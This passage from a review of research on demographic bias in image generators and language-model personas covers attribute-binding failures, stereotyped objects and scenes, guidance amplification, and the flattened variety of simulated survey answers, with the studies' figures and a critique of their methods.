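The last column is always the lowest, but not all of the drop comes from binding. A prompt with two colours gives the model two chances to get a colour wrong. If the errors were independent, GPT Image 1 would succeed about 78% of the time (0.92 for the two objects, times 0.92 for each colour), so its 61% suggests a problem with keeping the colours apart. Nucleus-Image also falls short, with 71% against an expected 80%. FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image did slightly better than their expected 44% and 71%. This is only a rough check, since the prompts in each column are different.

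For people, the closest recent test is *MultiBind* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which uses 508 real photographs of two to four people each, 1,527 people in total. Generators had to recreate each photograph from a reference picture of every person in it, a picture of the empty background and a prompt averaging 474 words that described "Subject A", "Subject B" and so on.

Software compared each generated person with every person in the original. Two people in a photograph may already look alike, so the researchers subtracted that resemblance and counted a mix-up only when a generated person looked noticeably more like someone else than before. They used human judgments to set the thresholds. A swap means people took on one another's features without merging. Dominance means one person's features spread to everyone. Blending means at least one generated person matched several of the originals.

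| Generator | People with the right face | Images with swapped faces | Images where one face dominates | Images with blended faces | Images with swapped appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 84.0% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 25.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 82.3% | 1.5% | 3.9% | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 58.6% | 3.2% | 14.5% | 53.7% | 2.5% |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 38.7% | 11.6% | 3.7% | 15.8% | 2.9% |
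| Qwen-Image-Edit | 43.7% | 17.1% | 11.7% | 31.5% | 22.9% |
| OmniGen2 | 41.9% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 26.5% | 18.9% |

Outright swaps were rare in the Google and OpenAI models, but about a quarter of their images contained a blended face. HunyuanImage blended faces less often, mainly because it preserved too little of each face to blend. "Appearance" includes features such as clothing and hairstyle, which the two weakest models often transferred from one person to another.

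The study did not score gender or race, and it gave the models pictures of each person instead of relying on a word such as "female". Its prompts were also much longer than most users would write, so its rates don't show how often "a female doctor and a male nurse" will come out reversed. The best models from early 2026 would probably get this right most of the time, because they kept much more complicated descriptions attached to the right people. But *MultiHuman-Testbench* (2025) found that even the best of about 30 models had trouble drawing the right number of people and keeping their identities from blending.

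No one seems to have tested current products with prompts that state a different gender or race for each of two people, and counted how often each person received the one stated.

### Two jobs in one picture

The best-known experiment with pairs of people, the Paired Stereotype Test in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024), left gender out of the prompts. It measured how strongly DALL·E 3 follows gender stereotypes when it draws two people with contrasting jobs, such as a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. Wan and Chang paired 20 jobs stereotyped as male with 20 stereotyped as female, in both orders, which gave 800 prompts. For comparison, they requested three pictures of each job on its own.

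A second version of the test, about rank, paired a senior role in an occupation, such as manager or leader, with a junior one, such as assistant or intern, and produced 216 pictures. None of the prompts in either version named a gender, so the test measures how the paired roles influence the genders shown, not whether the model follows instructions about gender.

Three people labelled each figure as masculine or feminine, and they agreed closely. Each figure counts as +1 if it matches the stereotype and −1 if it doesn't, and the stereotype score is the average times 100. A score of 0 means an even split, 100 means every figure fits the stereotype, and a negative score means most figures go against it.

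| Roles | One person | Two people | Two people, with FairCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs stereotyped as male | −30.00 | 49.74 | −1.38 |
| Jobs stereotyped as female | 50.00 | 45.00 | 5.38 |
| All jobs | 10.00 | 47.38 | 2.00 |
| Senior roles | −27.78 | 20.38 | −1.96 |
| Junior roles | 37.04 | 17.60 | 11.40 |
| All ranks | 4.62 | 18.98 | 5.09 |

For jobs, the overall score rose from 10.00 for one person to 47.38 for pairs, which means the share of people who fitted the stereotype rose from 55% to about 74%.

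The low score for single people is misleading, though, because it averages two large skews in opposite directions. When DALL·E 3 drew one person, it drew mostly women, both in "female" jobs (75%) and in "male" jobs (65%). The first skew fits the stereotype and the second goes against it, so they cancel out in the average. With two people in the picture, the "female" jobs hardly changed, while the "male" jobs went from 65% women to 75% men. For example, all three single pictures of a construction worker showed a woman, but only 15% of the construction workers in pairs were women.

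Women made up about 70% of the people drawn alone and 49% of those in pairs. That would fit a model that tends to draw one man and one woman, then gives each the stereotypical job. A model given "a female doctor and a male nurse" would also have to assign the jobs itself if it had encoded both genders but not which job went with each.

The language model that rewrote DALL·E 3's prompts may also be a cause, since it may have added "female" to many requests for a single worker and handled pairs differently. Wan and Chang's comparison can't separate the effect of rewriting the prompt from that of drawing the picture. The single-person figures come from few pictures, and the overall score for jobs varied between −5 and 20 across three rounds. Even 20 is far below 47.38, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Wan and Chang had also planned to include Stable Diffusion 2, but it usually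 failed to draw two people.

Wan and Chang then tried a fairness instruction, adding to each prompt the words "if all individuals can be a CEO or an assistant irrespective of their gender", with the roles changed to match. For the five most stereotyped jobs of each gender, this cut the score from 92.00 to 26.00. For rank, it moved the score from 18.98 to −11.12. Although the instruction asked for gender to be irrelevant, DALL·E 3 now gave women the senior roles and men the junior ones slightly more often than the reverse, which Wan and Chang call overshooting. The effect was mild, since about 56% of people went against the stereotype and the new score is closer to zero than the old one.

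In their alternative, FairCritic, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images checks several pictures from the same prompt for bias. If it finds any, it writes specific guidelines, which the system adds to the request for the next attempt. One round brought the job score down to 2.00 and the rank score to 5.09, a good result for prompts that leave gender open. Wan and Chang did not test whether the critic would leave a stated gender alone, and a correction aimed at an even balance could interfere when a user wants a male CEO and a female assistant in one picture.

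Wan and Chang also found a binding problem in the software that checks pictures. They asked BLIP, an older vision-language model, for the gender of a named worker and scored its agreement with human labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. BLIP scored 0.90 on pictures of one person but only 0.06 on pictures of two, where the question also specified left or right. FairFace, which labels each face separately, scored 0.89 on the pictures of two people. An automatic test for swapping could therefore give a wrong result because the checker mixed up the people, even if the generator did not.

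### Couples whose races the prompt stated

Journalists ran two sets of tests with prompts that stated an attribute for each person. In April 2024, The Verge's *Meta's AI image generator can't imagine an Asian man with a white woman* described dozens of attempts on Instagram with prompts such as "Asian man and white wife" and "Asian woman and Caucasian husband". Only one picture showed both races as requested, and almost all the others showed two Asian people. Asking for friends instead of couples did not help, and neither did replacing "white" with "Caucasian".

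CNN got similar results the next day. Thorbecke reported in *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* that requests for an Asian man with a white wife produced East Asian couples, and a request for a Black woman with a white husband produced Black couples. The tool did correctly draw a Black Jewish man with his Asian wife, and after many attempts it produced a white man with a Black woman. It refused when CNN asked for "an interracial couple".

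A model that draws an Asian woman in place of a white one has made a substitution, but the likely cause is a binding failure in which "Asian" spreads from one person to both. Word order may have affected which race spread. The Verge and CNN both asked for a Black woman and an Asian woman who were friends. The Verge put "Asian" first and got two Asian women, while CNN apparently put "Black" first and got two Black women. In every failed attempt that the two articles describe in detail, the race mentioned first spread to both people, which fits Shin and colleagues' findings about words early in a prompt. But the prompts in those attempts always mentioned a white person second, if at all, so they can't show whether "white" would also have spread if it had come first.

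Meta never explained the cause. The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) reported that, the day after the first article, even "Asian man in suit" returned an error message. About 40 minutes later, simple prompts worked again, but "Asian man and white woman" still produced two Asian people.

The second test involved Sora, OpenAI's video generator. For WIRED's *OpenAI's Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025), reporters made ten videos from each of 25 prompts. For the prompt "a couple with one Black partner and one white partner", five videos appeared to show such a couple and five showed two Black people. In all five failures, one partner wore a black shirt and the other a white one.

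Here Sora had clearly applied the colour words to the shirts instead of the people. "Black" and "white" describe clothes as naturally as they describe people, so colouring the shirts was another way to match the prompt. The same thing happened when the prompt described only one person. In four of the ten videos for "A white person running", the runner was Black and wore white clothing. All the runners in the videos for "A Black person running" had very dark skin.

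The shirts don't explain why both partners were Black. If the two words had affected only the clothing, the couple would probably have been white, as nearly all of Sora's couples were when the prompt didn't specify race. "Black" probably affected both people as well as one of the shirts. Even without a colour word in the prompt, seven of Sora's ten videos for "An interracial relationship" showed a Black couple. Ten videos per prompt are too few for a precise failure rate. A user who wanted one Black and one white partner might have had better results by also specifying the colour of their clothes.

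## When naming a group produces a stereotyped picture

A model can give every person the requested gender, race and age and still exaggerate the group into a caricature. Compliance is then complete, but spillover is large. Some spillover is reasonable. More women than men wear dresses, so a generator that sometimes puts a woman in a dress is reproducing a real difference, but one that puts every woman in a dress is exaggerating. The useful test is therefore whether the pictures show too little variety within the group. This requires comparing them, ideally with real people from the same group, or at least with pictures generated from the same prompt without the group named, because some generators produce uniform pictures whatever the prompt.

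### Cars for women and clocks for the elderly

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, measured how naming a group of users changes the objects that models draw, since objects are easier to describe than people. Their audit, SODA, covered five models: OpenAI's GPT Image 1, Google's Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL. Each model drew cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks. Every object had one neutral prompt, such as "car, one product only, no people", and nine that named a group, such as "car for women, one product only, no people". Each model produced 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000.

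A vision-language model, GPT-4o, then recorded eight features of each picture. It recorded four of these for every object: its colour, the background colour, and whether there was writing on the object or behind it. GPT-4o chose the other four to suit the object, such as body type for a car. A team member who had not worked on this step checked 1,040 of the labels and agreed with 92.3%.

The divergence score measures how far naming a group moves the pictures away from the neutral ones. If *P* gives the share of neutral pictures with each value of a feature, such as each colour, and *Q* gives the same shares for the group, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is

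JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P* / *M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q* / *M*)

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and the sums cover all the values. The result is 0 when the two sets have the same mix and 1 when they have no value in common. If all the neutral cars were silver and half the cars for women were pink, it would be 0.31. A group's score is the average over the eight features.

| Group named in the prompt | Average of five models | GPT Image 1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
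|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 0.302 | 0.382 | 0.214 |
| Women | 0.295 | 0.385 | 0.230 |
| Latinx | 0.291 | 0.317 | 0.250 |
| Black | 0.284 | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| Young adults | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.203 |
| Asian | 0.269 | 0.302 | 0.217 |
| Men | 0.266 | 0.327 | 0.190 |
| White | 0.234 | 0.253 | 0.211 |
| Middle-aged | 0.222 | 0.242 | 0.203 |

The low scores for white and middle-aged users suggest that the models' default objects already resembled the ones they generated for those groups. But two samples of 20 varied pictures will differ somewhat by chance, so a low score may not reflect a real effect. The team tested for this by shuffling the group labels at random. In GPT Image 1, 70 of 72 differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, but in Stable Diffusion XL only 18 of 72 were, so a score of 0.2 for that model may reflect little more than chance.

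It is also fair to object to the prompts. Someone who types "car for women" instead of "car" presumably expects a different picture, and there are few ways to show who an empty car is for without using a stereotype. A difference between the pictures is therefore weak evidence of a fault on its own. It would be stronger evidence if the model drew the same thing every time.

SODA measures that with a concentration score:

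concentration = 1 − *H*(*P*) / *H*ₘₐₓ

Here *H*(*P*) = −Σ *P* log₂ *P* is the entropy, a measure of how mixed the values are, and *H*ₘₐₓ is the entropy when all values are equally common. The score is 1 if all 20 pictures share one value, and 0.5 if they split evenly between two of four possible values.

In 852 cases (26.6%), all 20 pictures had the same value. FLUX.2 Pro made every laptop for women rose gold and every sofa for men charcoal grey, and GPT Image 1 made every teddy bear for Black people chocolate brown.

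The 26.6% is easy to misread. Choi and colleagues call it a share of the combinations of model, object and group, but there are only 360 of those. The percentage works only if each of the eight features is counted separately and neutral prompts are included, which gives 3,200 cases. Some cases are presumably trivial, such as 20 toasters with no writing on them. Neutral prompts sometimes produced equally uniform images. GPT Image 1 drew a sedan every time for the neutral prompt and a hatchback every time for young adults, so naming the group did not reduce variety there.

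The better examples of exaggeration are mixed sets that became uniform. In FLUX.2 Pro, 75% of the clocks generated from neutral prompts were analogue wall clocks. The clocks for men were all wristwatches, and the clocks for the elderly were all digital.

Some of the race results may not be stereotypes. Qwen-Image made every backpack for Black people black, and both it and GPT Image 1 made every car for white people white. As with the shirts in Sora's videos, the models may have applied the colour word to the object instead of the person. Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro responded to "cup for women" with menstrual cups, which is arguably a correct reading of an odd prompt, though Choi and colleagues consider it the most extreme bias they found.

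Average concentration ranged from 0.343 for Imagen 4 to 0.633 for Qwen-Image. Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL (0.401) seemed the most varied partly because they followed instructions badly. 22% of Imagen's pictures and 56% of Stable Diffusion XL's contained people or several products, even though the prompt included the words "one product only, no people".

The team also tested whether users could reduce stereotyping by asking for less of it. They added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to prompts for cars and sofas, using six of the groups and three of the models. They measured differences between groups by applying the same divergence formula to pairs of groups. These differences fell in every model, but concentration within groups did not.

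| Model | Change in differences between groups | Change in concentration within groups |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image 1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

GPT Image 1 had produced clearly different cars for men and women, but with the added words it produced nearly the same design for both. The overall change in concentration was not statistically significant, and FLUX.2 Pro's images became more varied, so the paper's abstract goes too far in concluding that such prompts collapse the variety within groups. Even asking for "a wide range of styles" raised average concentration, by 6.8%.

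At least one newer model still produces these patterns. When the team ran the car and laptop prompts on Google's Nano Banana 2, released in 2026, all 20 laptops for women were again rose gold, this time with floral decoration.

### What the model adds around a man or a woman

When a prompt asks for a person, naming the person's group can change the whole scene. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) assembled about 73,000 sets of three prompts that differed only in gender, such as "a person", "a man" and "a woman" on the shore of a lake. Three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.4, 2.0 and 2.1) each generated the images in a set from the same random noise, so differences within a set came from the gender word.

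Software then listed the objects in each picture. In most of the datasets, the objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for men and women, but the objects the model added on its own differed significantly in every dataset. Gender therefore mostly affected the parts of the picture that the user had not specified.

Wu and colleagues calculated a bias score for each object by dividing the number of times it appeared in pictures for men by its total for men and women. An even split gives 0.5. In the pictures Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from one set of captions, bow ties scored 1 and bikinis 0.01, which partly reflects what people wear. But salad scored 0.22, so it appeared about three and a half times as often in the pictures for women. Children scored 0.31 and skateboarders 0.89.

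These scores compare men with women but don't measure variety among the women, so they can't distinguish exaggeration from a real difference. The software also made some strange mistakes. In another set of captions, "cocktail dress" scored 1, meaning it appeared only with men, perhaps because the software mistook dinner jackets for dresses.

### Women from Venezuela and men from the Middle East

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, found a more harmful kind of spillover by accident. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photos of people from 27 countries, with 50 images per prompt. For women from several Latin American countries, the model's safety filter kept replacing images with black squares. The prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a woman from Peru", stated a gender and a country but no race.

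They ran the pictures that survived through a detector that scores how sexualised an image is.

| Woman's country in the prompt | "Sexy" score | "Neutral" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| India | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| UK | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 |

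Prompts for men averaged 0.04. The scores for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru would have been higher if the filter had not already removed 17 of their 150 images.

The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. The detector is supposed to give the probability of each of five categories, which shouldn't total more than 1, yet the two averages for Colombia add up to 1.24. Ghosh and Caliskan also looked at the pictures themselves and found that American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while the pictures of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women showed and emphasised their breasts and hips. The evidence is strongest for Latin American women, but the title's "women of color" is too broad, because women from Ethiopia and Japan scored lower than women from the UK.

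The same study measured how much the pictures varied within some groups, using prompts that named a country but no gender. The variance was between 0.10 and 0.12 for people from the USA, the UK, Germany and three other rich countries, and below 0.01 for people from Egypt, Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea. Some of this gap could be real, since Americans have very mixed ancestry, but real differences in appearance can't explain a tenfold gap between Germans and Egyptians.

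*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* reports a similar result for race. The researchers used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 1,000 images for each of six races and measured how similar the faces within each race were. White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least, with an average similarity of 0.61 among the Middle Eastern faces. In a small sample of those, all the men had beards. The similarity scores came from a network trained to recognise race, which could make faces of the same race seem more alike than they are. But the same measure fell to 0.41 when the researchers trained the generator further on varied real photographs, so much of the original similarity was avoidable.

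The researchers also showed six pictures of bearded Middle Eastern men to volunteers, who then estimated a higher share of bearded men in the region than people who had seen no pictures. Telling the volunteers that the pictures were AI-generated made no significant difference.

In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) gave three versions of Stable Diffusion prompts for 93 stigmatised identities, such as "a person who is Native American" or "a person who has psoriasis". Skin tones were more uniform for racial and ethnic identities than for the others, which is partly to be expected because people of any race can have psoriasis. A comparison with photographs of real Native Americans would be fairer, but the study used general collections of faces. Its comparison between versions is more useful, and shows that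 Stable Diffusion XL, the newest, produced about 30% less variety in skin tone than the older two.

A model can also produce uniform skin tones when the prompt does not state a race. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with prompts that gave only a job, a place or a surname. Google's Imagen 4 Fast drew lighter and more uniform skin than the other two.

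### Older people who smile and sit indoors

Osinga, Jintaganon and colleagues (2025) made the best recent comparison for age in *Biases in an artificial intelligence image-generator's depictions of healthy aging and Alzheimer's*. They generated 528 images each with DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6. Some prompts stated an age, such as "photorealistic portrait of an older person" or the same prompt with "elderly woman". The control prompts asked only for a person, a man or a woman, and a third set mentioned dementia. Four researchers described each picture without knowing which model or prompt had produced it.

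In DALL·E 3, 36.9% of the people in the "older" and "elderly" pictures looked happy, compared with 12.4% in the controls. About half were visibly indoors, against 7%, and 46% were visibly sitting, against 5%. None of the pictures from either model contained a walking stick, a walker or a hearing aid, even when the prompt mentioned dementia, so the stereotype was not one of frailty.

The figure for sitting probably overstates the difference. The researchers recorded every posture as either sitting or impossible to tell, and DALL·E 3 showed more of the body when the prompt stated an age, which made sitting easier to see. The paper's counts also add up to 190 pictures of older people, although the researchers planned for 168. Neither problem is likely to explain such large gaps.

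The images of older people still varied. Most of the people were not smiling, and their surroundings were more varied than in the controls, which rarely showed any. Judged by loss of variety, this is considerable spillover but not strong exaggeration. The pattern did not appear in Midjourney, which drew no visibly seated people for either kind of prompt and showed no significant difference in setting. DALL·E 3's smiles and living rooms may have come from a language model that rewrote the prompts, but Osinga and colleagues could not check this.

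An older study, *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* (Martens, Virgin and colleagues, 2025), is less informative. The researchers ran 31 prompts about old age through DALL·E 2 in 2022 and again in 2023. They concluded that the images favoured negative emotions, but their test found no significant difference in how often positive, neutral and negative expressions appeared. They had no control prompts for younger people, and some of their prompts included words such as "frail".

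Models could also exaggerate age by making old people look older than the prompt specified. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) describes elderly portraits with exaggerated wrinkles and harsh lighting, but bases this on a handful of images. A much larger test suggests that models rarely make people look far too old. In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) gave three models 12,960 prompts that each stated an exact age, a nationality and a gender, such as a selfie of "a 32-year-old Canadian male". The average error was between 3 and 5 years, according to two age-estimation programs. One of the programs estimated that only 3% to 5% of the people generated by two of the models looked more than 11 years too old.

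### How guidance can sharpen a tendency

Skewed training pictures can explain why a model leans towards rose gold laptops for women. They don't so easily explain why it draws them 20 times out of 20. A likely contributor is guidance, a setting that makes pictures fit the prompt more closely. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then amplifies the difference:

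final prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

When the guidance scale *w* is 1, the model uses its ordinary prediction for the prompt. Developers usually set *w* higher because the pictures then match the prompt better. Choi and colleagues ran Imagen 4 and Stable Diffusion XL with *w* set to 7.5.

In an idealised model, guidance gives each possible picture *x* a weight of

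*p*(*x*) × *p*(prompt | *x*)ʷ

where *p*(*x*) is how likely the picture is without any prompt and *p*(prompt | *x*) is how well the prompt fits it. Suppose the model can draw only two laptops, one rose gold and one silver, which are equally likely without a prompt. If the rose gold one fits "laptop for women" twice as well, its share of the results is 2ʷ / (2ʷ + 1). That is 67% when *w* is 1, 92% when *w* is 3.5 and over 99% when *w* is 7.5. A two-to-one preference has become near certainty.

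Guidance can even turn a rare stereotype into the usual result. If silver laptops were ten times as common to begin with, rose gold would make up only 17% of the laptops when *w* is 1, but 95% when *w* is 7.5.

Image generators only approximate this formula. They apply guidance to noisy, unfinished pictures at every step rather than reweighting finished ones, and they can produce far more than two pictures. Guidance also can't explain the differences between the models in SODA. FLUX.2 Pro ran at a guidance setting of 3.5 and produced more uniform objects than the two models that ran at 7.5, although the same number can have different effects in different models. A direct test would vary *w* within one model and count the rose gold laptops at each setting.

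## When a language model is told to write as a member of a group

Language models can also exaggerate a group's traits, often in response to a persona prompt, which assigns the model an identity, such as "You are a 70-year-old Black woman", before giving it a task. It is hard to tell from the text whether the model has followed this prompt, because a 70-year-old Black woman could have written almost anything. It is more useful to check whether the model's answers resemble those of real people in the group and vary as much as theirs do.

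Novelists use persona prompts to draft characters and dialogue. Researchers use them to simulate surveys, which costs much less than paying respondents, and companies use them to try out products on imaginary customers. How much harm a flawed persona does depends on the use. Stereotyped wording can spoil a novel even if only one character comes from the group. A pollster who simulates a hundred women needs a hundred different respondents, so a loss of variety within the group is a worse problem than stereotyped wording. A persona can also make the model perform worse on an unrelated task, such as answering a chemistry question.

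### Resilient women and blue-eyed men

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) studied the words GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used when told to describe themselves as a member of a group. A typical prompt was "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Each model wrote 90 descriptions for each of 15 combinations of race and gender, or 2,700 in total. The researchers then looked for words that were significantly more common in descriptions of one group than in descriptions of the groups that English speakers tend to treat as the default. For Asian women, a word had to be significantly more common than in descriptions of White people, and also more common than in descriptions of men.

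| Group | Some of the distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| White people | blue, fair, blonde, freckles |
| Black women | strength, resilience, beautiful, crown |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, almond-shaped, silky |
| Latina women | vibrant, curves, rhythm, beautiful |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, modest, headscarf, flowing |

A sentiment program rated none of the distinguishing words as negative, so a filter for insults would miss them. There is nothing wrong with describing one Black woman as "resilient", but the models used the word far more for Black women than for most other groups. Some words on the lists are not stereotypes. For example, "an" counted as distinctive of Asian people, presumably because English requires it before "Asian".

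A prompt with only a race and a gender doesn't force a stereotyped answer, at least for Black and White people, even though it leaves the model little else to write about. In an earlier study, Black and White Americans responded to the same prompts, and their descriptions contained a smaller share of words from a published list of racial stereotypes than the model's did. The list is a crude measure, though. GPT-3.5's White personas contained more of the list's "Black" words than the Black personas did, because those words include "tall" and "athletic".

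The pattern also appeared in fiction. When the models wrote 30 stories about each group, the only words that distinguished the default groups, apart from explicit labels, were neutral ones such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian people featured martial arts, and those about women of colour had determined, hardworking heroines.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 show similar patterns. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found "resilience" among the most common distinguishing words for Black men and women in five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. "Petite" still appeared for Asian women and "vibrant" for Hispanic women, while the words for White men included "beer", "computer" and "honesty". In interviews for *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI storytelling tool, one writer complained that the female characters were "timid, quiet,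 shy".

*Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites evidence that language models sometimes replace the opinion a prompt requested with one stereotypical of the persona's group. Image generators can make a similar substitution when a stated attribute conflicts with the rest of the prompt.

### When the group crowds out the topic

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) asked GPT-4 for comments that various people had supposedly posted to an online forum. On the topic "Computers and Electronics", the comments by "a person" were about computers, but those by "a nonbinary person" were mostly about identity and LGBTQ+ activism, even though the topic, unlike a request to describe yourself, does not invite any mention of identity.

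CoMPosT is a method for measuring this kind of caricature. In a caricature, a reader can recognise the group whatever the topic, but recognition alone is not enough, since a 70-year-old might reasonably write about pensions differently from other people. The method therefore has two steps. First, a classifier tries to distinguish the group's comments from those by an unspecified "person" on the same topic. If it can't, there is no caricature. The second step measures whether the group has displaced the topic. It places every comment on a line between text typical of the topic and text typical of the group, and calculates

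exaggeration = (*a* − *t*) / (*g* − *t*)

where *a* is the average position of the comments being tested, *t* is the position of comments that had a topic but no group, and *g* is that of comments that had a group but no topic. Suppose the general comments on computers sit at 0.1, the nonbinary person's comments with no topic sit at 0.5, and that person's comments on computers sit at 0.4. The score is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, so the comments are three quarters of the way from computers to identity.

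The team tested 15 personas, with 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic. The classifier recognised every group better than chance, but did worst on "man" and "woman". Exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was higher for broad topics such as "Health" than for narrow ones, perhaps because a narrow topic gives the model something else to write about.

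A low exaggeration score does not rule out stereotypes. The comments GPT-4 wrote as women scored low because they mostly kept to the topic when the prompt gave one, but when it gave none, GPT-4 had "a woman" praise her new vacuum cleaner. The method also doesn't compare the simulated comments with those of real people, so it can't show how often nonbinary people bring up their identity when discussing computers, though presumably they do so less often than in GPT-4's simulations.

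### Less variety than real people

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared language models' answers with people's. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and tested four models in mid-2023, including GPT-4. The prompts told each model to speak from the perspective of one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman or a baby boomer. Both the models and the people wrote free-text answers to questions about subjects such as immigration, with 100 answers per group.

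All four models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and nearly every measure. The 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three of five categories. Comparing the models with people on this measure is slightly unfair, because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models'. But the measures of wording and meaning, which did not depend on a rater, mostly showed the same difference.

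The researchers blame the lack of variety on training that rewards a model for producing the likeliest text. They tried raising the temperature setting, which makes word choice more random. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote gibberish, but its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

They also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it, to test whether the models sounded more like members or like outsiders imitating them. On the question of what it is like to be a member of the group in America, they made 24 comparisons per group (six measures on each of four models). The answers the models wrote as a "White person" were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of the comparisons, and those written as a "non-binary person" were in 16. On political questions, answers written as a "woman" were significantly closer to the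 imitations in 26 of 48 comparisons. This is probably because online text rarely states its author's race or gender, so a phrase like "a White person" is often written by someone describing another person. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

Current models still produce too little variety. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the profiles of real survey respondents. Each profile stated party and ideology as well as age, gender, race and education. The table compares the simulated answers with the real ones for one survey of American political opinion. A value of 1 means that the two match.

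| Measure, relative to real respondents | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, was the furthest from human answers on every measure. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, while the other two answered them separately, which may have made its answers more consistent. Because the profiles stated party and ideology, the results show that models stereotype political groups, but they don't show how much race, gender or age contributed.

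Telling the model that real people often hold mixed views weakened the correlations, but mainly by making each persona's answers more random. When real respondents answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, they switched sides 8.1% of the time. Qwen's personas switched 15% to 18% of the time with this instruction or other common remedies, such as a higher temperature or an invented life story. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each persona lasting traits, such as a low interest in politics and a few departures from the party line, and then adjusting the answers to be more consistent. This lowered Qwen's rate to 7.4% but helped GPT-6.1-Sol less.

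### Rating an insult as a Black woman

Giving a model a persona from a particular group can also make its answers less like that group's. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on 7,210 tweets, Reddit comments and work emails. Human annotators had rated each text on a five-point scale for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. The models rated the texts first with no persona, then with a prompt that stated one or two attributes, such as "woman", or "Black" and "woman" together.

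They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five ratings with the ratings from the group's real members, using the score

*s* = 1 − EMD / 4

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. A perfect match scores 1.

In instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chatbots, stating "Black" in the prompt lowered the match with Black annotators' offensiveness ratings by 0.074, which is like moving 30% of the probability one step further from those ratings. Stating both "Black" and "woman" lowered it by 0.087. The next table shows why, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 1 (very offensive).

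| Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Change when the prompt stated the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than the average annotator did, but the models overstated the difference by about half. Women's ratings barely differed from the average, so most of the change the models made for women did not reflect their actual ratings.

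Higher ratings usually brought the models closer to human ratings, however, because without a persona the models rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 on average against 0.58). The match did not worsen even for Asian annotators, who rated emails as slightly less polite than average. A persona can therefore make a model more accurate by offsetting its low ratings, without reflecting how the group rates emails.

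The problem may come from instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. Base versions of the same models, which lack this training, gave ratings closer to those of each racial and gender group when the prompt named that group. But their ratings matched people's less well to begin with, so switching to a base model is not an easy fix.

### Worse answers to unrelated questions

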